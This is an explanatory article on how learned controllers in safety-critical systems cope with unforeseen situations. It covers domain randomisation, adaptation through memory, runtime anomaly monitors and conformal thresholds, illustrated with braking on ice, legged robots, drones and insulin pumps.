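# Unknown unknowns in learned controllers: adapting to unforeseen situations in safety-critical control

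## What counts as an unforeseen situation for a controller

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. Autopilots, cruise controls, walking robots and insulin pumps all contain one. Engineers call the physical system, including its actuators and sensors, the plant, and they traditionally derive the controller by hand from a mathematical model of the plant. A learned controller is instead trained on data or in simulation, and is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters. Training has made it possible to control difficult plants automatically, but it covers only the situations in the data or simulator. In safety-critical control, where a wrong command can injure or kill, engineers also have to consider what happens in situations that nobody thought of.

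### The feedback loop

Any controller runs in a loop of measuring, deciding and acting. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor reads the patient's glucose, the controller computes a dose, a pump delivers it, and the next reading reflects the dose along with whatever the patient has eaten in the meantime. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write one turn of the loop as

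x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

where k counts time steps. The state x(k) holds the quantities that describe the plant, such as the position and speed of a car. The action u(k) is the command that the controller sends. The disturbance w(k) stands for influences that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a meal. The function f, called the dynamics, gives the next state. The controller is a second function, the policy π, which supplies the action: u(k) = π(x(k)), or u(k) = π(y(k)) where only sensor readings y(k) are available.

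There are two common ways to learn π. In imitation learning, an expert, such as a human driver or a slower, more elaborate controller, demonstrates the task, and training fits π to the recorded pairs of state and action. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead writes a reward that scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts π by trial and error, often in a simulator, to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Schoellig and colleagues list the stability and safety guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model of the plant as "none intrinsic". Both methods shape π only where there is experience to learn from. A neural network still returns an action for every input, but Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, see no theoretical reason to expect a sensible action far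 from the training data.

### A car that brakes on ice

Take a car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. Its state consists of its speed v and the remaining gap D. The action u is the commanded deceleration, at most 6 m/s². The actual deceleration is λu, where λ expresses how much of the command reaches the road. Under constant braking the car needs a distance of

d = v² / (2λu)

to stop. On a dry road λ = 1, and full braking stops the car in 400/12 ≈ 33 m. On ice λ = 0.25, the best available deceleration drops to 1.5 m/s², and the car needs 400/3 ≈ 133 m.

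Suppose every training run took place on dry road and the learned policy brakes fully from 40 m away. On a dry road, the car stops with almost 7 m to spare. On ice, the policy sends the same commands and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 17 m/s. This example assumes the designer didn't account for ice. Designers of real cars know about it, but a less familiar cause of equally weak braking would give the same numbers.

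The proportional brake model simplifies how tyres behave on ice. A real tyre delivers gentle braking more or less in full up to a limit, beyond which a harder command only makes the wheel slip. A light touch of the brake might therefore reveal nothing unusual on real ice, whereas in the model it is enough to reveal λ, since a command of 1 m/s² produces 0.25 m/s². The model also ignores slopes, reaction delays and anti-lock systems.

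In the braking example, the safe set contains the states that violate no safety requirement, which are those with D > 0. Schoellig and colleagues stress that a later violation is unavoidable from some of these states. For example, a car 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is still in the safe set but will hit the obstacle. To prove safety, engineers therefore look for a smaller region, called an invariant set, in which some permitted action always keeps the state inside. For the braking car the condition is D > v²/(12λ), so the distance must exceed v²/12 on a dry road and v²/3 on ice. A region computed for a dry road thus includes states from which a car on ice can no longer stop in time. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) considers emergencies of this kind, in which regions that designers marked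 as safe beforehand are no longer valid.

The other term is the operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) in which a system is approved to operate. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. But a domain lists conditions that somebody thought to write down. A car maker could avoid the problem of icy roads on paper by excluding them from the domain, but the brakes can still weaken on a warm, dry day, well inside the domain, for a reason nobody listed.

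### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, popularised the terms "known known", "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" at a press briefing in February 2002. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) opens with a quotation from that briefing. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) applies the terms to control, with Newtonian physics as a known known and random noise with an unidentified mean and variance as a known unknown. Freezing rain can bring unknown unknowns for a walking robot or a car.

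These categories map fairly well onto the equation. Known knowns are the part of f that engineers can write down. Known unknowns usually enter through w, whose next value the designer cannot predict but can bound or describe with a probability distribution. An unknown unknown is a change that neither f nor the description of w allows for, such as a drop of λ to 0.25 in a design that fixed λ at 1. The category depends on the design as much as on the weather. If the designer had specified that λ lies between 0.2 and 1, the same ice would have been a known unknown, and a cautious policy could have begun to brake 167 m away.

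Authors disagree about whether a situation must be unforeseen only by the system or also by its designers. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, defines unknown unknowns as aspects of the world that the system's models do not capture. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also defines them relative to the model, which does not represent its own lack of knowledge. Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, also require that the designers did not foresee the situation. A sinkhole that the engineers have discussed but the network has never encountered would therefore qualify under Dietterich's definition but not under Dusparic and Cardozo's.

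They also disagree about what makes a situation unknown. *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) counts a scenario as unknown if it occurs in deployment but was absent from development and testing. This is the simplest criterion, and researchers can apply it directly by withholding some scenarios from the training data and including them in the test data, as Banerjee and Gupta did in eight benchmarks. They add that such scenarios need not look statistically unusual, which distinguishes them from out-of-distribution inputs, those that are improbable under the distribution of the training data. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) adopts a working definition of "out-of-distribution" but concedes that machine learning has no well-defined one.

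Mao and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which unknown unknowns are hard to simulate, hard to predict, and often lack enough historical data for scientific modelling. Ordinary ice hardly qualifies, even if one team forgot to account for it, because anyone can measure how tyres grip on it.

The most demanding definition comes from economics. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues treat this "Knightian" uncertainty as the closest formal concept to the unknown unknown, and argue that machine learning largely leaves it out. In an example they borrow from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, nobody could have stated the probability that the wheel would be invented, because doing so required already having the idea of a wheel. Economists also use "Knightian uncertainty" more narrowly. The textbook *Dynamic Programming*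 (2024) uses it to mean that the probability distributions of outcomes are unknown, which is also called ambiguity. A designer who lists ice as a possible condition but does not know how often it occurs faces ambiguity, though most engineers would still call that a known unknown.

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, holding that economists may treat people as though they assigned a probability to every event they can conceive of. A designer could follow Friedman by adding an entry for "anything else" with a probability of one in a million. The probabilities would then sum to one, but the designer could not compute a response because the entry has no dynamics f. Lehman and colleagues address whether the concept is useful in practice if nobody can calculate with it. They note that an aircraft carrying more fuel than the trip requires copes better with many events that nobody predicted.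 Some policies therefore handle surprises better than others, even when nobody can say how likely those surprises were.

Banerjee and Gupta's criterion, with Dusparic and Cardozo's addition, is the most usable for building and testing controllers. Together they define an unknown unknown as a situation that was absent from training and testing and that the designers did not list as possible. The limitation is that every test consists of situations that some tester could imagine. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about many current evaluations, which vary objects or positions within a family fixed in advance. Success in these evaluations shows transfer within that family but gives little evidence about unknown sources of change.

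Designers also cannot solve the problem with a longer list. Dietterich recalls two old results from AI research. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but there must also be no potato in the tail pipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action. Dietterich adds that a complete model would not be desirable, because a more complex model needs more training data to reach the same error rate.

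### The plant, the inputs or the right behaviour

Unforeseen situations can alter different parts of the control loop. The plant may change, so that the same action in the same state has a different effect, as when a car drives on ice. The inputs may change while the plant stays the same. Maguire and colleagues give the example of lane markings distorted by wear or construction work. Or the right behaviour may change. If a road worker waves the car into the oncoming lane, the brakes and cameras work as before, but keeping to the lane is now wrong.

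Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make finer distinctions in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They factorise the joint probability of one step of interaction into five components: the distribution of starting states, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward. The transition dynamics correspond to the plant, the starting states and observations to the inputs, and the reward to the right behaviour. A fault in the implementation of the policy fits best under the plant if it is in the actuators. They also classify shifts separately by when they arise, which can be between training and deployment, during operation, or both.

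These kinds sometimes overlap. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robust reinforcement learning, classifies friction, gravity and wind as changes of dynamics, and lighting and blur mainly as changes of observation. But moving an object may change the observations, the dynamics and the task feedback together. In another of Maguire and colleagues' cases, a hand suddenly appears in a robot arm's workspace, which is both an unfamiliar image and a reason to stop the task.

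Success against one kind of shift is poor evidence of success against another. In small grid-world experiments with three standard learning algorithms, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component they changed. None of the published studies they selected tested a shift in the observation mechanism or in the implementation of the policy. A claim that a controller is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the shift.

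Different kinds of unforeseen situations also call for different responses, even though they can produce similar measurements. If the measured speed falls more slowly than the brake command implies, the road may be slippery or the speed sensor may be faulty. The controller should brake earlier if the road is slippery, but stop relying on the reading if the sensor is faulty. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to infer from data which component has changed.

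A change in what counts as the right behaviour can also be hard to detect, because measurements of the plant may not show it. Dusparic and Cardozo write that a system that can no longer meet its goal would have to recognise this, judge whether partial success is better than failure, and find a substitute goal or propose one to a person. They doubt that designers should let systems redefine their own goals without human supervision, even where it is technically possible.

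### Why adaptation makes verification harder

The obvious way to handle a changed plant is to change the controller too. After a second of weak braking, a program could compare the commanded 6 m/s² with the measured 1.5 m/s², set λ to 0.25, and brake from much further away the next time. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, calls for control systems like this that respond to threats nobody specified in advance. The same passage notes that neural-network policies are already difficult to verify formally.

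Adaptation adds to that difficulty. With a fixed policy, a verifier has to show that x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k)) stays in the safe set for every disturbance in the assumed range. With an adaptive policy, π also depends on parameters θ(k) that change with the measurements. The proof must therefore cover x and θ together, for every θ that any history of measurements could produce, including histories from situations that nobody modelled. In the braking example, suppose a faulty sensor doubles the apparent deceleration on a dry road. The fixed policy would still stop the car in time, but the adaptive program would set λ to 2 and start to brake 17 m before the obstacle, which is half the distance the car needs.

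The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants separate assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays static in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The agency says learned AI can be assured during design and validation, as quoted in Urban Air Mobility News. It warns that adaptation in learning AI may degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise considers certification based on a single pre-deployment snapshot poorly suited to systems that change in service. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive spacecraft, judges exhaustive testing of these spacecraft infeasible because the combinations of states and subsystem interactions grow too fast.

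Freezing the controller doesn't make it safe either. On ice, the fixed policy hits the obstacle at 17 m/s every time. *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a research programme at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, aims to make systems provably robust to known unknowns through design before deployment, and to handle unknown unknowns through monitoring and adaptation during operation. For unknown unknowns, it aims to ensure safety only "when possible".

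## Preparing the controller in training

Engineers do most of the preparation in simulation, where they can change the plant as often as they like and a crash does no damage. The standard technique is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many versions of the plant in the hope that the real one will resemble some of them.

### Randomising the simulator

The engineer starts by choosing what to vary. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the common choices, which include mass and its distribution, friction, the strength and delay of actuators, sensor noise, late observations and outside disturbances. Each parameter gets a range, and one set of values for all of them forms a vector ξ. In the procedure that *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes, the program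 draws a new ξ at the start of every training episode and runs the simulator with those values. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts a single policy π to raise its average score over all the draws:

J(π) = E_ξ [ E( r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ) ]

Here r(k) is the reward at step k, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The inner average is over the random events within an episode, and the outer average is over the draws of ξ.

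*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained without randomisation stayed upright in simulation about as often as the other policies, but made the physical bicycle vibrate strongly and fall immediately.

Suppose the braking car's policy is trained in a simulator that draws λ, the share of the brake command that reaches the road, uniformly between 0.2 and 1. The policy's only inputs are speed and distance, so to stop on every road it has to brake early enough for the worst one. It starts to brake 167 m from the obstacle, and on a dry road it eases off whenever it has room to spare. The car then slows at a steady 1.2 m/s² and takes almost 17 s to reach the obstacle. If the inputs also showed that the road was dry, the policy would hold the car's speed until 33 m from the obstacle and reach it in 10 s.

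Averaging can also hide crashes. Full braking from 100 m stops the car only if λ is at least 1/3, so a policy that waits until 100 m to brake crashes on one in six of the sampled roads. Training will still select this policy if the reward for speed outweighs the penalty for those crashes. Adversarial training addresses this by replacing the outer average with the worst case. A second algorithm searches for the parameters or disturbances under which the policy performs worst, and the policy trains on those. For the braking car, the search would find λ = 0.2 and the policy would learn the slow approach. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) studies the related problem of which simulated tasks to sample for training. But these methods choose only among scenarios that the simulator can produce, so an adversary can't test the policy with a stuck speed sensor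 if the simulator can't represent one.

### What wide ranges cost

Drone controllers can show the same caution as the slow approach on a dry road. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) explain why this happens in quadrotors (drones with four rotors). In a state that is critical for a weak drone, a randomised policy without memory must take the action that saves the weak drone, even when it is flying an agile one. In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulation on a course with a sharp turn. With a 260 g drone, a policy trained on drones of random weight between 250 and 500 g took 2.63 s, compared with 1.54 s for a policy trained only at 260 g.

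In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case, in which a two-legged robot of about 19 kg had to walk with a 15 kg load or on an oily floor. One policy was trained with loads of up to 20 kg and friction down to 0.05, a range that included both conditions. In simulation it learned to walk on its knees, which kept it stable across that range, but Dai and colleagues scored every run as a failure because the task was to walk upright. A policy trained on a narrower range, with loads of at most 3 kg and friction of at least 0.4, failed every trial on the real robot in both conditions.

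An intermediate range often works best. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot's error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s after training with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) likewise found that performance did not improve steadily as ranges widened, and that the best width depended on the task and the algorithm.

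*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the plant as accurately as is practical and then randomising over the remaining uncertainty. This is sensible if the plant does not change after it is measured. It is counterproductive for unforeseen changes, because narrowing the range of randomisation leaves out more of what could happen later.

### Adapting through memory

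A policy that remembers recent events can avoid much of this loss in performance. Just before the 167 m mark, the braking car could brake lightly with a command of 1 m/s² and work out λ by comparing the command with the deceleration that follows. On a dry road it would then drive on and brake at about 33 m, losing almost no time. On real ice it would have to brake harder to learn anything. The policy adapts through its input while the network's weights stay fixed. Its action now depends on a summary h(k) of recent states and actions as well as on the current state: u(k) = π(x(k), h(k)).

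Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, gave this idea an influential form for a 12 kg four-legged robot. They trained it in two phases, both in simulation:

1. The policy learns to walk with inside information. The simulator supplies 17 numbers that a real robot could not measure directly, including the load and its position, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. One network compresses them into a vector z of eight numbers, and the policy uses z along with the robot's state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
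2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator knows the true z, so this is ordinary supervised learning. While the module learns, the simulated robot walks with the module's own imperfect estimates, so that the training data include stumbles as well as good walking.

On the real robot, the adaptation module replaces the inside information. It updates its estimate of z ten times a second, while the policy issues commands a hundred times a second. The estimate need not be physically correct, because the policy does not need to distinguish between parameters that affect the robot in the same way. Not having to estimate the physical parameters seems to help. In simulated tests with parameter ranges slightly wider than in training, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 56.5% for a version that tried to estimate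 the physical parameters, 62.4% for plain domain randomisation and 76.2% for a policy that received the true z.

Later comparisons also favour memory. When Dai and colleagues kept their wide training ranges and added an RMA-style module, success in simulation rose from zero to 70% under the load and 95% on the slippery floor, although the success rate under the load varied widely between training runs. In Zhou and colleagues' test with the 260 g drone, a policy with memory needed 1.56 s, almost as little time as the specialist. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a real quadrotor with added payload, a robust but non-adaptive controller oscillated so badly that the researchers stopped testing it with heavier loads, while the adaptive controller held its position with all of them.

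Such a policy is hard to verify even though its weights are fixed. It would probably count as "learned" rather than "learning" AI under the FAA's distinction, but its behaviour still depends on its history. As with the adaptive braking program, a proof has to cover every value of h that the sensors could produce, including those from faulty readings.

### Damage and loads that nobody simulated

Researchers still use RMA's two-part design. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) applies it to infer properties of the robot's own body. Other recent systems use broader training or a longer memory.

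Eschmann and colleagues sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a specialist policy for each, and then trained one small network to imitate all 1,000 policies. The network has 2,084 parameters and carries a memory from step to step. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. A linear formula using only the network's memory could predict a simulated drone's ratio of thrust to weight with high accuracy, even though nobody had trained the network to estimate it.

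In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used a program to generate about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their limbs, masses and motor settings. Their policy can use up to 18 s of history, including from before a fall. An unstable two-legged robot fell on its first attempt but walked steadily by its third.

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged robot, fitted with an arm, that keeps working after a leg motor fails. One network estimates from recent measurements which of the twelve leg joints is faulty, and another limits how far the body may lean towards the damaged leg.

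These groups all tested real robots in conditions outside their training:

| Work | Varied in training | New in the test | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Loads up to 6 kg, uneven ground | 12 kg load; stairs on a hiking trail | Carried the load with a high success rate; 70% of trials on the stairs |
| Eschmann and colleagues | Rigid drones with four matching propellers | Flexible frame; mixed propellers | Stable flight along set paths |
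| Zhou and colleagues | Thrust loss of up to 50% on one rotor | 70% loss | Flew fast between waypoints |
| Liu and colleagues | Body shapes, masses, motor settings | Locked knee; stilts; lower legs cut off | Walked again, after 2–3 s with the locked knee and 7–8 s with the cut legs |
| Zhong and colleagues | Weakened leg joints | Locked joint while placing an object 90 cm up | 14 of 20 stayed up, 9 of 20 finished |

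The evidence in the table varies in strength. Liu and colleagues give no success rates for the damaged robots, so their tests show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens. Zhong and colleagues counted every trial and also tested familiar faults. With one of these, a joint that had lost all power, the robot stayed up in 16 of 20 trials at the same height and finished in 13. By comparison, the unfamiliar fault reduced performance somewhat, but performance did not collapse. Zhou and colleagues compared two methods directly in simulation. At 60% thrust loss, plain randomisation succeeded in 31% of runs and the policy with memory in more than 70%.

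The tests also differ in how far they depart from training. Kumar and colleagues had varied the load in training, and the 12 kg test load was heavier than those. A locked joint is a new kind of fault for Zhong and colleagues' estimator, but the estimator only has to classify each joint as faulty or healthy, so a locked joint still fits one of its categories. Liu and colleagues had varied joint limits and motor settings widely, and a locked knee may resemble an extreme case of these. Stilts and missing lower legs are further from anything in their simulator.

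Even new combinations of familiar parts can make a controller fail more often. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) describes one policy for many combinations of robot arm and hand. The policy grasped objects in 89% of attempts with the pairs used in training, but in only 51% with pairs held back for testing. Varying each factor separately therefore does not guarantee that a policy will work with every combination.

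### Can training cover a future that nobody described?

Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning leaves out a qualitatively unknown future by construction. Its standard formalism, the Markov decision process, specifies the states, the actions, the rule for moving between states and the reward. The algorithm searches for the best policy in that world, usually on the assumption that the policy will be deployed in the same world. Randomisation replaces this world with a distribution over worlds, but someone still has to specify the distribution.

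Memory does not remove this limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, an optimal policy trained on a fixed distribution of tasks acts to find out which task it faces, then carries out a solution it has already learned. The objective does not require it to solve a new kind of problem. RMA fits this description well, because it uses half a second of history to select a z, and the policy has already learned to walk with that z.

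They also warn that heavy optimisation for anticipated risks can make an agent more brittle, because it learns to rely on the assumptions of its training. If λ never changes within a training episode, a braking policy gains nothing by measuring it more than once, so it will not adjust when a road turns from dry to icy halfway through a stop. Kumar and colleagues guarded against this by redrawing parameters at random moments during episodes. Eschmann and colleagues kept the drone's parameters constant within each episode, yet their drone still held its height when someone rested a tool on it in flight, possibly because their simulator applied random outside forces.

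Lehman and colleagues contrast machine learning with biological evolution. In the late 1980s, European zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly through waters where their ancestors had never lived. Machine learning developers usually anticipate a set of situations and train one policy on them. Evolution instead keeps many lineages going at once, each in effect a bet on how to survive, and real events eliminate those that fail. Organisms also keep creating new situations for one another, and any part of an organism can change, including the way it learns.

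The comparison has a weakness as a model for engineering. The mussels were chosen as an example after they had succeeded, and evolution produces robustness through a process in which other lineages die out. Engineers cannot filter passenger aircraft that way, so they would have to do the filtering in simulation, where someone has again decided what can occur. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no work that has directly tackled Knightian uncertainty through open-ended search, which tries to reproduce in software the way evolution continually produces new forms.

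The main reply is that sufficiently broad training yields general competence. Liu and colleagues argue that a policy trained on enough different bodies must learn general strategies for working out what it is controlling, much as large language models learn to pick up new tasks from their input. In simulations with ten robot models it had never encountered, their policy covered an average of 96% of the distance to a goal, compared with 99% for specialists trained on each robot. Eschmann and colleagues make the more modest assumption that training can cover nearly every realistic drone. Such training would leave fewer situations unforeseen, but the assumption offers little insight into those that remain.

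Lehman and colleagues, writing in January 2025, answer that large models still fail in surprising ways however much data they train on, and call those failures a moving target. Liu and colleagues' results with robots on stilts and cut legs, published eight months later, are evidence against the strong form of the argument, that a controller is competent only in situations its designer listed. They don't refute the weaker form, that nothing in the training guarantees competence beyond that list. Liu and colleagues name their hand-designed space of training robots as a limitation and suggest that language models might generate the tasks instead.

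A policy's ability to adapt to a surprise may depend largely on whether the surprise shows up in signals the policy has learned to interpret. Stilts, loads and missing limbs all change the movement that follows a command, and these policies train on that relation. Eschmann and colleagues met a different kind of surprise when some of their real drones bobbed slowly up and down, probably because velocity readings arrived late. Adding a delay of 10 to 30 ms in simulation reproduced the bobbing. Their training had varied the lag of the motors but not the delay of the readings, and the policy appears to rely heavily on changes in velocity to infer what kind of drone it is flying. They suggest adding such delays to the randomisation used in training.

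## Detecting that something is wrong

Even a policy with memory can miss something unexpected, so engineers often add a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the control loop and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, defines a monitor as a score computed from the observations and actions so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold. A good monitor rarely raises an alarm in runs that succeed, and raises one early in runs that fail.

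### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

The simplest score measures how far the current input lies from anything on record. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a neural network to turn each normal observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar observations. For a new observation with embedding e, one of their scores is

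s = −max_i cos(e, e_i)

where e_i are the stored embeddings and cos is the cosine of the angle between two of them. A score of −1 means that an identical observation is on record. Other detectors compress and reconstruct each camera image, and use the reconstruction error as the score. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) complains that research on driving has examined a narrow range of detectors under limited conditions.

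A novelty score misses any change that doesn't affect its inputs. The braking car measures only its speed and distance, and 20 m/s at 100 m is as ordinary on ice as on a dry road. The score can also respond to differences that don't matter. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an image detector that separated clean roads from damaged ones almost perfectly, but they attribute this to the two sets of images coming from datasets with different cameras and locations. The detector also gave false alarms on lane markings.

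An ensemble measures something else, which is how well the training data pin down a prediction. The engineer trains M networks on the same data from different random starting points, and the score is the variance of their predictions:

s = (1/M) Σ_m ( f_m(x, u) − f̄(x, u) )²

Here f_m(x, u) is the next state that network m predicts and f̄ is the average prediction. The networks agree where they had plenty of data and can disagree elsewhere. They can also agree on a wrong answer. If all of them trained on dry roads, they all predict that full braking slows the car at 6 m/s², even on ice, so the variance there is close to zero. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, warn that uncertainty estimates are misleading when the agent's representation of the world is too limited, because the agent is then confident and wrong.

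### Predicted and measured motion

Comparing the model's prediction with what happens next reveals the ice. A dry-road model predicts that full braking will slow the car by 0.6 m/s in a tenth of a second. On ice the car slows by only 0.15 m/s, which leaves a gap, or residual, of 0.45 m/s. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to build a detector for reinforcement learning. It defines a transition as out of distribution if its probability differs between training and deployment. A neural network learns the transitions of the training environment, and the detector scores the latest transition by how badly the network reconstructs it.

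The residual appears only once the car brakes, because the dry-road model is also correct on ice while the car cruises. A policy that waits until 40 m to brake would get its alarm within a fraction of a second, but far too late to stop. Testing the brakes lightly further out would give more warning, but a command of 1 m/s² produces a residual of only 0.075 m/s in a tenth of a second, which sensor noise could hide. An inaccurate model also produces residuals when the plant has not changed.

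### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate α and collects n scores from normal operation that played no part in training the detector. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most α. For α = 0.1%, the engineer needs at least 999 scores, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest of them.

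A new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Successive readings from one drive are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. A thousand readings from one foggy morning are poor evidence of what is normal on a sunny afternoon. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore calibrates on whole trajectories, counting each as one data point. Strict thresholds then take much longer to calibrate, because a car can record 999 readings in minutes but may need months to record 999 drives.

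The resulting guarantee limits false alarms on data like the calibration data. It doesn't limit missed detections, so a monitor that never sounded an alarm would satisfy it. Calibration on normal data cannot guarantee detection at a chosen confidence level for every kind of novelty, because a novel transition may get a low score. Prashant and colleagues nevertheless present their detector as providing such a guarantee. The limit on false alarms can also fail after a harmless change. If all the calibration drives took place in summer, the monitor's false alarm rate in winter may be far above α. Some researchers also use conformal methods to retune a safety filter during operation.

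### Changed equations behind normal data

A monitor can estimate the plant's equations from a stretch of recent data and check whether they still match those of normal operation, rather than checking one prediction at a time. Banerjee and Gupta (ICLR 2026) argue that unknown unknowns call for this approach because they change the dynamics while the data keep their usual distribution. In insulin delivery, for example, glucose readings and doses might both stay within their usual ranges while each unit of insulin lowers glucose by less than before. In Banerjee and Gupta's benchmarks, the values recorded during the unknown unknowns did not differ significantly from those recorded in normal operation, but the coefficients of the recovered equations did differ.

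Whether the claim is right depends on which distribution it refers to. Each measurement can look normal on its own while the way it follows from the previous one changes, and under Prashant and colleagues' definition those transitions are out of distribution. The claim also does not hold for all unknown unknowns. For example, a sinkhole that no designer thought of would look highly unusual on camera.

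Six of the eight benchmarks are simulated, two each for drones, an aircraft and automated insulin delivery. The other two are real recordings, one of a blocked insulin tube and one of epileptic seizures. The seizure recordings test whether a method can detect changed dynamics, but they involve no controller. The training data include ordinary anomalies and leave out only the unknown unknowns.

Banerjee and Gupta also argue that two common practices have inflated the published scores of anomaly detectors. The first, point adjustment, credits a detector with finding an entire anomaly if it flags any time step within it. Suppose a recording of 1,000 time steps contains one fault lasting 100 steps, and a detector flags 5% of all steps at random. It finds about 5 of the 100 faulty steps and raises about 45 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty steps found with the share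 of alarms that are correct, is about 7 out of 100. But the chance that it flags at least one faulty step is over 99%, so point adjustment raises its score to about 81. The second practice is tuning the alarm threshold on the labelled test data, which isn't available in deployment.

With both practices, untrained methods matched or beat the learned detectors. One of them just compared the mean, spread and skewness of each window with those of a window from the training data. Existing methods did much worse on the new benchmarks without the two practices.

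Banerjee and Gupta's method, SPIE-AD, divides the recordings into windows and fits a differential equation to each. It starts from a list of candidate terms, such as products of the measured variables, and keeps the few that explain the window best. With three variables and terms up to second order, there are ten candidates. A small neural network then makes the coefficients less sensitive to noise by refining them while keeping them close to the first estimate. A new window's score is the average inner product of its coefficients with those from normal windows. Conformal calibration on further normal data gives an interval for this score, and a score outside that interval raises an alarm.

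SPIE-AD beat the other methods on all eight benchmarks and on six further datasets of real anomalies, without point adjustment or threshold tuning on test data. These are the F1 scores on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, simulated (UAVEMA) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Drone, simulated (UAVSimG) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Aircraft, simulated (F8Stuck) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
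| Insulin cartridge fault, simulated | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked insulin tube, real | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures, real | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The gap between simulated and real data matters in practice because SPIE-AD looks for the kind of compact equations that a simulated plant follows but a real plant may not. The method also needs new settings for each application, and it misses some real events.

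### A blocked insulin cartridge

The same research group had already applied the idea to insulin delivery. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, start from a fault in the insulin cartridge of the Medtronic 670G pump, which held back insulin without being recorded in the pump's logs. The patient notices only that glucose stays high. A natural reaction is to take an extra dose, for instance by entering a meal they did not eat. If the delayed insulin and the extra dose act together, glucose can fall dangerously low.

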